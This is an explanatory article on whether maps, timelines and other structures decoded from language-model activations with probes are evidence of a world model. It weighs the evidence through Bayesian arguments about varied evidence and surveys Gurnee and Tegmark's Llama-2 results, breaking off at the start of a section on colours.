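# Many structures in one representation: when does it show that a neural network has a world model?

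## What does it mean to find many structures in one representation?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Its developers train it on text alone, without maps, calendars or chronologies. Yet researchers have found arrangements of the numbers inside such networks that match things outside the text, such as the positions of cities, the order of historical years and the cycle of the months. They disagree about what these arrangements show. Some take them as signs of a *world model*, which is roughly an internal stand-in for what the text is about. Others hold that the way people use words is enough to produce them.

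In the best-known example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered a rough map of the world from the numbers at layer 50 of Llama-2-70b, a language model from Meta. From the same layer, they also recovered a timeline of when historical figures died. Geography and chronology have little to do with each other, so knowing where the Caspian Sea lies doesn't help you work out when Dante died. Two such matches in one layer may therefore be stronger evidence of a world model than either alone, and a third unrelated one, such as a calendar, may be stronger still, depending on what the rival explanation predicts.

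The rival to a world model is usually called *surface statistics*. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase for a long list of correlations that a network has memorised without a causal model of the process that generates its training sequences. A world model is an understandable model of that process. Gurnee and Tegmark add that it would be more compact than the list, and that a network might arrive at it while compressing its training data. The Gradient's essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* illustrates the difference with a parable. Two friends play the board game Othello and call out their moves. A crow outside the window cannot see the board, but after many visits it starts to call out moves of its own, and they are almost always legal. Either the crow has learned which calls tend to follow which, or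 it is somehow keeping track of the discs.

### Activations, probes and word embeddings

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens.

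The computation runs through a stack of layers. A small example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Othello-GPT turns each move into a list of 512 numbers. Each of its eight layers then computes a new list for that move from the lists one level below, for that move and the moves before it. An *activation* is the list at one layer for one position in the input. In Llama-2-70b, each activation has 8,192 numbers. A *representation* is all or part of the activations, considered as carrying information about something.

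Nobody can read a latitude off 8,192 numbers by eye, so researchers train a second and much simpler model to do it, a *probe*. Gurnee and Tegmark's procedure is typical. They ran the names of *n* places through the network one at a time and saved the activation at the last token of each name. This gave a table *A* with *n* rows and one column for each number in the activation. A second table, *Y*, held the true latitudes and longitudes (or, for people, the years of death). They then fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights *B* that minimise

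$$\lVert Y - AB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions *AB*. Each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, which is what makes the probe linear. The second term penalises large weights at a rate λ, and so keeps the probe from fitting accidents of its training examples, a real danger with thousands of weights per coordinate. The minimum has an exact solution,

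$$\hat{B} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y ,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. To set λ, researchers try several values and keep the one that best predicts examples left out of the fit. They then score the finished probe on names that played no part in training it.

The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} ,$$

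with $y_i$ the true values, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions and $\bar{y}$ the mean. Suppose three people died in 1400, 1500 and 1600. Guessing 1500 for all of them gives squared errors that add up to 20,000, and an R² of 0. Guesses of 1420, 1500 and 1580 bring the sum down to 800 and R² up to 0.96. Guessing the three dates in reverse order brings the sum to 80,000, and R² is then −3. Negative values do occur in practice: Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reports them for probes that had to locate places on a continent missing from their training data.

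A good score shows only that a linear function can extract the property from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark say that this does not imply that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned some of the structure credited to the network. They give the example of activations that contain a separate marker for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe trained on the correct coordinates could learn to match each marker to its country's latitude and longitude. It would then produce a good world map, but the geometry would be in the probe rather than the activations.

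One more object belongs among the basics, because much of the dispute turns on it. A *static word embedding* assigns each word one fixed vector, computed from *co-occurrence*, that is, from how often words appear near each other in a body of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give the mathematics. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear within the same short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the probabilities of each word by itself. Methods such as word2vec in effect compress a large table whose entries are approximately

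$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} .$$

An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. The embedding keeps the strongest patterns in this table and drops the rest, so words that occur with similar words get similar vectors. A word's vector then stays the same in every context. As Barenholtz points out, *sharp* has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", and a name of several words gets the average of its words' vectors. This crudeness makes static embeddings a useful comparison, because anything a probe can recover from them was available from word associations, without a network to process the name.

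### A definition of "world model"

People use the term "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, they propose a minimal definition that experimenters can check, and illustrate it with a hypothetical network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner.

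The world *W* is the state of a real living room. A camera, which they treat as an observation function α, turns the room into input data *X*. The network computes from *X* an output *Y*, the signals to the robot's motors. Now cut the network at some layer. Its first part, $f_1$, computes the activations *Z* from the input, and its second part, $f_2$, computes the output from the activations:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y .$$

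Next take a floor plan with the robot's state marked on it. This simplified description is *M*, and $\varphi_1$ is the function that leads from the real room to the right mark on the plan. The activations contain the world model *M* if there is a function *g*, in effect a probe, such that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha ,$$

where the small circle means "apply the function on the right first". The equation compares two routes from the room to the plan. Someone can walk into the room, see where the robot is and mark the spot. Or they can take the camera image, run the network as far as the cut and apply the probe. If the two routes end at the same mark, the network contains the model. (Real networks are rarely exact, so approximate agreement has to do.) The scheme carries over to the map in Llama-2 without much strain:

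| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Map in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | the living room | the Earth and its places |
| α | the camera | people writing about places |
| *X* | camera images | text |
| *Z* | activations at the cut | activations at one layer |
| *g* | a simple readout | the ridge regression probe |
| *M* | the robot's state on a floor plan | latitude and longitude |
| *Y* | signals to the motors | probabilities for the next token |

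Both *g* and $\varphi_1$ must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Usually *g* must be linear, while $\varphi_1$ can be any function that a person could describe in understandable terms. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, since one could pick any *g* and call its output *M*. The definition also concerns what is inside the network, so good performance alone does not satisfy it. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

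Even with simple functions, some cases that meet the equation are trivial, and the definition comes with further conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers *M* straight from the input. Formally, no function *h* from *X* to *M*, of a class comparable to that of *g*, satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. If a linear function could get the floor plan from the raw camera pixels, we would learn nothing about the network by finding the plan in its activations. This is a practical worry because even random processing preserves a fair amount of what is in the input. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues probed an untrained copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, the probes got only about a quarter of the squares wrong, against 47% for always guessing "empty". The problem is worse with language, because co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model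 of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Gurnee and Tegmark's map and timeline as a case where it would take more work to establish that the network *learned* them in this sense.

It is *emergent* if no simple function *h* recovers *M* from the output either, meaning that no such *h* satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$. A network trained to classify the sentiment of a text fails this condition for sentiment, because its output already gives the sentiment. Llama-2 isn't trained to output coordinates, but a linear function of its output probabilities might still recover them, since French words presumably become likelier after the name of a French town. This condition therefore needs checking too.

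The *causal* condition links the model to what the network does. Take some simplified aspect *A* of the output, such as the robot's motion, and let *h* now be the function that extracts *A* from *Y*. The model is causal if there is a function $\varphi_2$ from *M* to *A* with

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g ,$$

in other words if the mark on the floor plan is enough to predict how the robot moves. A representation can fail this completely. The activations might consist of two parts, with a perfect floor plan in one of them, while the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. To find out, researchers intervene: they change the activation deliberately and see whether the output changes as the model predicts. Radford and colleagues did so in 2017 with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When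 they fixed that unit at zero the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one it produced positive text. The unit did not determine which character came next, and it did not have to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reserve the term "causally complete" for a model that fixes the whole output, and do not expect to find one in a system like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they suspect that the most anyone will find is a *local* world model, one that operates for some inputs only.

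All of this concerns the state of the world at a moment and leaves out the effects of actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set those effects aside for later work, but others consider them essential. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term for systems that maintain an internal state, model how that state changes, and generate testable predictions. A map and a timeline do not meet that standard, and Gurnee and Tegmark call them only "basic ingredients" of a world model. In the minimal sense, a world model is an internal state that represents the state of the process behind the data. This sense is more useful for judging decoded maps, provided it keeps the causal condition that the network uses the internal state in its computation.

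### The argument and the counterargument

No single publication seems to state the argument from many structures whole. Its parts are scattered through the literature, most of them in Gurnee and Tegmark, who find space and time in the same models and conclude in favour of coherent representations over superficial statistics. A reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Probes recover several structures, such as a map and a timeline, from the activations of one network.
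2. These structures are unrelated to one another.
3. They sit in one representation.
4. If the network had learned only surface statistics, their joint recovery would be unlikely.
5. It is therefore more probable, given their joint recovery, that the network has a world model.

There is little doubt that researchers can recover many structures from one representation. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, for example, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) find both time and geography in the output vectors of commercial models without training a probe. They draw an axis from a few early examples to a few late ones (or the geographical equivalent) and measure how far along it other texts fall.

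The rest of the argument is less secure. It needs latitude and year of death to leave unrelated traces in text, which doesn't follow from their being unrelated as subjects. "One representation" is also a loose term. A layer with 8,192 numbers can hold many unrelated things, and two probes on that layer may be reading quite different parts of it. The argument depends most on the claim that the structures would be unlikely to be recovered together if the network had learned only surface statistics, and a probe's R² is not evidence about that. The step to a world model also assumes that a network with such a model *would* be likely to show these structures. Finally, probes don't show whether the network uses what they find, so the causal condition needs another kind of evidence.

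The counterargument is that text already contains all of these regularities. Places in one region share a vocabulary, as do people of one century, and Karkada and colleagues argue that how often two words for places or times occur together depends on the distance between those places or times. A network that had learned only these associations could therefore yield the map, the timeline and the calendar together. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, but for this reason holds that successful decoding alone cannot show whether a network has a world model or only the associations.

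## When do several findings count for more than one?

Findings of different kinds can support a hypothesis better than many similar ones. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell called this the *consilience of inductions* in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*. A hypothesis has this kind of support if it was devised to explain one class of facts and then, without adjustment, also explains a quite different class.

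Whewell thought much less of success with more facts of the same kind. Ancient astronomers explained the motions of the planets by epicycles, small circles whose centres travel along larger circles. Their tables predicted eclipses correctly, although the planets do not move like that. Newton's theory of gravitation did the harder job of explaining different kinds of facts. An attraction towards the sun that weakens with the square of the distance explained both Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the sun, and his first two laws, which describe how each planet moves along its ellipse. Nobody had seen a connection between these laws before. Universal gravitation, inferred from small disturbances in the motions of the planets and the moon, then explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift that had seemed unrelated to those disturbances.

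Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. This now seems a little strong, since general relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but Newton's theory is still an excellent approximation.

He added a second test, about how a theory grows. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they began to weigh their materials, the theory's defenders had to suppose that phlogiston made things lighter. The theory of gravitation needed no such addition, because the tides and the flattened shape of the earth followed from the same attraction between all matter. The test applies to both sides of the dispute about language models. An explanation from surface statistics would do poorly if it needed a new supposition for every structure that researchers decode, and much better if one supposition covered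 them all.

The standard modern example is Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole, a fixed amount of substance. In 1913, Perrin pointed out that thirteen different ways of measuring it agreed (Schupbach 2018, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*). The methods relied on phenomena as different as the jostling of particles in water and radioactive decay. If matter were not made of molecules, there would be no reason for these measurements to agree.

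Perrin's thirteen methods all measured one number, and their agreement on it was striking. The map and the timeline in Llama-2 have no common number on which they could agree. They are more like Newton's case, in which one hypothesis accounts for several classes of fact, but Newton's law also implied exact figures. The hypothesis that a network has a world model is much vaguer about what the model covers, and a network could have a good map and no timeline. How much the two findings together support the hypothesis therefore depends on probabilities.

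### Multiplying the evidence

Let *W* be the hypothesis that a network has a world model and *S* the hypothesis that it has learned only surface statistics. Suppose for simplicity that one of the two is true. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of a finding *F* on their relative probability:

$$\frac{P(W \mid F)}{P(S \mid F)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(F \mid W)}{P(F \mid S)} .$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the finding is on each hypothesis. A finding that is probable on *W* is not evidence for *W* over *S* if it is equally probable on *S*.

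With several findings, it is tempting to work out a ratio for each and multiply them. This is legitimate if the findings are *conditionally independent* on each hypothesis: once we assume *W*, learning one finding must not change the probability of another, and the same must hold once we assume *S*. Then

$$\frac{P(F_1, F_2, F_3 \mid W)}{P(F_1, F_2, F_3 \mid S)} = \frac{P(F_1 \mid W)}{P(F_1 \mid S)} \times \frac{P(F_2 \mid W)}{P(F_2 \mid S)} \times \frac{P(F_3 \mid W)}{P(F_3 \mid S)} .$$

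An invented example shows how much depends on this condition. Let the prior probability of a world model be 0.2, and let the three findings be a map, a timeline and a calendar. Each has probability 0.9 given a world model and 0.3 given surface statistics, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent on both hypotheses, the joint ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The prior odds of 0.2 to 0.8 become 6.75 to 1, and the probability of a world model rises to about 0.87. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, derive a general formula for *n* independent and equally reliable sources that all report the same thing. In the notation of the example it is

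$$P(W \mid F_1, \ldots, F_n) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,x^n} ,$$

where *h* is the prior and *x* is the likelihood ratio turned upside down, here 1/3. Because *x* is raised to the power *n*, even mediocre evidence soon becomes overwhelming.

Now change one thing. Given surface statistics, let a single common cause be responsible for all three findings. It is present with probability 0.294. If it is present, each finding has probability 0.9, and if it is absent, each has probability 0.05. Any one finding still has probability 0.3 given surface statistics, since

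$$0.294 \times 0.9 + 0.706 \times 0.05 \approx 0.3 .$$

Somebody who examined the findings one at a time would notice no difference from the first version. Their joint probability, however, is very different:

$$0.294 \times 0.9^3 + 0.706 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.214 .$$

Without a world model, the joint probability of the findings is 0.214, compared with 0.3³, or 0.027, if they were independent. With a world model, the findings are still independent, and their joint probability is 0.9³, or 0.729. The joint ratio is therefore 0.729/0.214, or about 3.4, which makes the final probability of a world model about 0.46.

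| Findings so far | Joint ratio, independent | Probability of *W* | Joint ratio, common cause | Probability of *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| one | 3 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.43 |
| two | 9 | 0.69 | 3.38 | 0.46 |
| three | 27 | 0.87 | 3.40 | 0.46 |

With a common cause, nearly all the support comes from the first finding. Given surface statistics, that finding raises the probability that the common cause is present from 0.29 to 0.88. The probability of the second finding then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, close to the 0.9 given a world model, so the second finding adds little support. The third adds almost nothing. The joint ratio cannot rise above 1/0.294, or about 3.4, however many findings of the same sort are added, so even a hundred decoded structures would leave the probability of a world model at 0.46.

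The argument is weaker still if we already know that the common cause is present. If the common cause is equally probable on both hypotheses, its presence favours neither. Each finding then has probability 0.9 whether or not the network has a world model, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a world model stays at 0.2. For language models, the proposed common cause is the way word use varies with place and time, and the dispute is largely about whether this variation is strong enough to make the findings so probable.

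A result of 0.2 is not evidence against a world model. Both explanations may be true, although the example treats them as exclusive. Schupbach points out that hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. If one already explains a fact, the fact gives us no further reason to accept the other. Word associations could likewise explain why a probe finds a map in a network that also has a world model, and the map would then not be evidence of that world model.

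### Unrelated subjects and independent findings

Multiplying requires findings that are independent *given the rival hypothesis*, and unrelated subjects such as geography and chronology do not guarantee that.

Suppose a pupil correctly answers a question about rivers and another about kings, and her teacher wonders whether she studied or copied from the boy next to her, who is good at everything. The subjects are unrelated, but if she copied, one correct answer makes the other much more probable, because both came from the same boy. A third correct answer would not help the teacher decide, even if it were in another unrelated subject, such as chemistry.

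Whether several findings are independent depends on which rival explanation they are meant to exclude. If a teacher suspects that a pupil guessed, three correct answers are excellent evidence against it, because lucky guesses on separate questions are independent and three in a row are improbable. Similarly, a probe's good score might be an accident of the particular names in its test set. A map of cities and a timeline of historical figures use separate sets of names, so two such accidents would be close to independent, and finding a third structure would make this explanation hard to maintain. The findings are not independent in this way if the suspicion is that they come from associations in the training text, because every probe reads activations of a network trained on that same text.

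Findings about closely related subjects can also be independent, so whether two subjects are related is a poor guide to whether findings about them are independent. Latitude and climate are closely related, but probes for the two could still provide independent findings if the rival explanation is a separate accident in each test set.

### Findings that exclude a rival

Scientists often rely on findings that are far from independent, and Schupbach asks why such findings are valuable. His main case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He first satisfied himself that currents and evaporation were not the cause. To test whether the granules' unusual size and shape was responsible, he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. To test whether the cause was a sexual drive in pollen or some vital force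 in organic matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Perrin later used Brown's results and many further experiments to argue that the movement came from within the liquid.

These experiments do not meet the condition of independence. If the motion came from a vital force in pollen, seeing it in one species would make it much more probable in the next. The experiments also don't differ much from one another, since in several of them Brown changed only the particles. According to Schupbach, they are diverse in the relevant sense because each new experiment could exclude an explanation that the earlier ones had not. The favoured hypothesis would explain the result well if the experiment found the effect again, and the remaining rival would explain it well if the experiment did not.

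This fits the arithmetic. Whether or not findings are independent, the value of the latest one depends on its probability given each hypothesis *and everything found so far*:

$$\frac{P(F_n \mid W, F_1, \ldots, F_{n-1})}{P(F_n \mid S, F_1, \ldots, F_{n-1})} .$$

A new finding has a large ratio only if it is improbable under the version of the rival that survived the earlier findings. This is why one piece of rock was stronger evidence against the vital force than any number of further pollens could have been. In the example with a common cause, the third finding had a ratio of about 1.01, because it was almost as probable under the surviving rival as under the world model. Suppose we add a fourth finding of another sort, with probability 0.9 given a world model and 0.05 given surface statistics, even if the common cause is present. Its ratio is 18, which raises the probability of a world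 model from 0.46 to 0.94.

On Schupbach's account, findings are diverse relative to the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. A finding that rules out one rival does not count against the others, and "surface statistics" covers a whole family of explanations. The 0.05 in the example would have to hold for the most plausible members of that family, which is hard to achieve in practice.

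Repeated detection can also mislead in a way that only a change of method reveals. Schupbach mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that early electron microscopists saw in bacteria. It looked like a part of the cell until experiments showed that its appearance depended on how researchers had prepared the samples. Micrographs of many species would not have exposed the mistake if researchers had prepared all the samples the same way. Researchers have found many structures in neural networks, but often with the same kind of linear probe, so these findings could also share an error.

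### When varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) treat that worry formally in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. They ask how much a positive test supports a hypothesis if we aren't sure that the instrument works. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports correctly. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability *a* whatever the facts are. We assign probability *r* to the instrument being reliable.

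Suppose that we have one positive report and can get a second, either from the same instrument or from a new and independent one. Most people would choose the new instrument. Bovens and Hartmann show that this is the better choice only if

$$2(1-a)(1-r) < 1 .$$

If *a* and *r* are both low, two positive reports from a single instrument support the hypothesis more than one positive report from each of two instruments. For example, if *a* = *r* = 0.2 and the tested consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 7.25 for the single instrument and about 5.06 for the two. A randomiser with *a* = 0.2 seldom gives two positive reports in a row, so the second report makes it more probable that the instrument works, which also strengthens the evidence from the first.

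Their other result bears more directly on probes. If the same instrument tests two *different* consequences of the hypothesis and gives positive reports on both, the second report can *lower* the probability of the hypothesis, because it makes the instrument more likely to be unreliable. This happens most readily if the instrument is probably unreliable, if an unreliable one nearly always gives positive reports, and if the consequences are not very probable even when the hypothesis is true. For example, suppose the instrument has a probability *r* = 0.2 of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability *a* = 0.8. Let each consequence have probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Starting from a prior of 0.2, the first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.210, and the second lowers it to 0.205.

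A linear probe applied to a map, a timeline and a calendar is one instrument testing three consequences. If such probes would report structure in almost any large table of activations, each new success should make us more suspicious of the probe. The remedy is calibration, which Bovens and Hartmann also model. To calibrate a probe, researchers test it on cases whose answers are already known, and show, for instance, that it fails on randomly shuffled labels. A probe shown to fail where it should has a low *a*, so its successes count for more.

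Researchers still dispute how general these results are. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. If they are systematically biased instead, the usual preference for varied evidence is correct, although complications return when independence is a matter of degree. Varied evidence seems particularly useful against bias, since a biased instrument keeps repeating the same error. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models because an unreliable instrument in either of them provides no relevant information. Real instruments are rarely that bad. If a probe detects markers for countries and researchers mistake them for a map, the probe has still provided some information about the network.

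### Unification, and which hypothesis it favours

Another reason to expect many structures to favour a world model is that a single model would *unify* them. Myrvold (2003) makes this idea precise in *A Bayesian account of the virtue of unification*. A theory unifies two phenomena if it makes one informative about the other, although they would otherwise seem independent.

Myrvold illustrates this with the backward motion of the planets. Seen from the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes stop and move backwards for a while, always when they are opposite the sun. In Ptolemy's earth-centred system, each planet's epicycle could have had any speed, so the connection with the sun is an unexplained coincidence. In Copernicus's system, the planet appears to go backwards when the earth overtakes it. Once we know how long the earth and the planet take to go round the sun, we also know how often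 this happens.

Newton's law has the same virtue, and here Myrvold follows the mathematics. Suppose that the force on every planet varies with its distance *r* from the sun as $r^{\lambda}$, with one unknown exponent. For nearly circular orbits, a planet's acceleration is proportional to $r/T^2$, where *T* is its period. Kepler's third law says that *T* is proportional to $r^{3/2}$, so the acceleration is proportional to $r^{-2}$ and λ is −2. But λ can also be calculated from a single planet. If the point at which it is farthest from the sun shifts by *p* degrees in each revolution, then

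$$\lambda = \frac{1}{(p/360 + 1)^2} - 3 .$$

Newton held that the planets' orbits do not precess, and setting *p* = 0 again gives an exponent of −2. Only if we assume a single power law can we infer from one orbit's lack of precession how the periods of all the planets are related.

Myrvold proves, without assuming that nature is simple, that unification in this sense adds to a theory's support. The support that two phenomena give together equals the sum of what each gives alone plus a term for unification. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that this analysis takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. They may be right, but the example can measure only the narrow kind of unification, and the result is a problem for the argument from many structures because the rival hypothesis is the one that unifies the findings. If the findings come from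 surface statistics with a common cause, the map makes the timeline much more probable, whereas given a world model the three findings are independent, so the map does not change the probability of the timeline.

Defenders of the argument would gain only a little by answering that a network which models one part of the world will very likely model the others too. Even if a world model produced all three structures or none, their joint probability could be no higher than 0.9. The joint ratio would then be about 4.2, and the probability of a world model about 0.51.

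These considerations have recently reached research on neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose standards for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to find causal explanations of what happens inside a network. The field needs some, in their view, because two groups had analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid and contradicted each other. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Unification and simplicity are among the virtues that they find current methods neglect. Another is *co-explanation*, which measures how much better an explanation *E* accounts for the data together than one would expect from its success with each item alone:

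$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

They call the remaining part of an explanation's success *descriptiveness*, the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities. Unification is the same quantity as co-explanation, averaged over data that might be observed. Applied to the example with a common cause, and with logarithms to base 2, the measures come out as follows:

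| | World model | Surface statistics with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −0.46 | −5.21 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 2.99 |
| Total | −0.46 | −2.22 |

The world model is ahead by 1.77 in the total, which corresponds to the joint ratio of 3.4. Its whole advantage comes from the separate findings, because it makes each of them more probable than the rival does. Co-explanation cancels more than half of that advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend these virtues for comparing explanations, and the comparison is essential here because the claim that one world model would account for all the findings supports a world model only if no equally unified account of the text would do so too.

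## Which structures have been decoded from language models?

Real findings are scores, whereas the arithmetic above assumed that a network either has a map or doesn't. These scores vary considerably between structures and depend on the test. Most of the argument began with the scores that Gurnee and Tegmark published.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names. Their world set consists of towns, natural features and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The American set also includes counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York set comes from the city's list of schools, churches, bridges and other sites. For dates, they used well-known people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They put all works by the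 same author or musician in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe couldn't date one Stephen King novel from the dates of the others.

They ran the names through three sizes of Llama-2 and six models from Pythia, a family of smaller open models, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer to the activation at the last token of each name. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Llama-2 also did much better than Pythia, probably because its training text was nearly seven times as long. For Llama-2-70b, at 60% of the way through the layers, the scores on unseen names were:

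| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

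With an R² of 0.911, the typical error is still about 30% as large as the error from always guessing the mean. For New York the figure is 80%, so the decoded map of the city is very inaccurate. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this because most of the sites are obscure, and they suspect that a large enough model would do better. R² also depends on how widely the true values are spread, so a timeline of three thousand years can score well with errors that would make a timeline of one decade's headlines useless.

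The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can fit far more complicated relationships than a weighted sum. On Llama-2-70b, it scored at most 0.015 higher than the linear probe, and it scored slightly lower on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the network represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear function is enough to decode them.

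Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name, or adding that the place was in New York, made little or no difference to the probe's scores. The network seems to compute a place's rough location whenever its name comes up, even when the text doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, the scores improved when the probe used the activation at a full stop added to the end.

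To give the probes less room to memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted much smaller ones to the activations' *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. With only a few components, a probe could put the names in roughly the right order, from south to north or from early to late, but it needed many more to give accurate degrees or years. They think the order is prominent in the activations, and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert the network's own coordinates into degrees and years.

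### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Most of the variation in the latitudes and longitudes of the world's towns is presumably between countries, so a probe could get a high R² by placing every town in the middle of its country. It would need only country markers to do this, which is the possibility that worried Gurnee and Tegmark.

They tested this by leaving all of one country's names out of the probes' training data, then using the probes to predict where those places are. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured *proximity error*, the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true position than that place's own predicted position is. Random predictions would give 0.5.

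For Llama-2-70b, the average error for places in a country rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data excluded that country. For states it rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and for New York boroughs from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. The error for dates rose far less, from 0.115 to 0.119 for centuries of death and from 0.105 to 0.122 for decades of release.

Unrelated country markers could not produce these results, because the probe would have learned nothing about the marker for the missing country. But the probes usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to other places and in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the network has learned some geography and that the probes memorise how to translate it into degrees. They call this weak evidence, since the network might have a hierarchy of markers that cross national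 borders. A marker for Scandinavia, for example, would let a probe trained without Norwegian towns put Oslo near Stockholm. Missing centuries are easier to place than missing countries, because a century usually has a neighbour on each side, and language and names change gradually between them.

### Neurons that follow place and time

To find out whether the network uses these features, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single *neurons* (units that each compute one number) whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons responded to the true location or date of every type of thing in the datasets. Such neurons are good evidence against the worry about probes, because their weights came from next-token training alone, without anyone giving them coordinates.

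They then intervened on a few of these neurons in Llama-2-7b, the smallest of the three Llama-2 models. One time neuron's value has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the network the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

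In another experiment, they fixed a neuron at zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this most worsened the model's prediction of the next token. For one space neuron, seven of the ten worst cases came just before a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as the code for tropical savanna. This makes sense because climate depends heavily on latitude. In the worst case the loss rose by 2.1, so the correct token became about eight times less probable (assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual). The results for the time neuron are harder to interpret. Only two of its ten worst cases had a digit of a year as the next token, and most of the others came at or inside the title of a song or album.

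Gurnee and Tegmark consider the neurons very strong evidence that the network uses features of space and time. The network clearly uses these neurons for some predictions, but it is less clear whether it uses anything like the whole map, because they changed only one neuron at a time and the lists of worst cases are weak evidence about ordinary text. They write that their representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", and conjecture that a fuller causal model uses them.

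### Colours and directions

Researchers had already found that language models represent relations between colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words in three older models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. For the human side of the comparison, they used the 18 most common terms from a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour chips.

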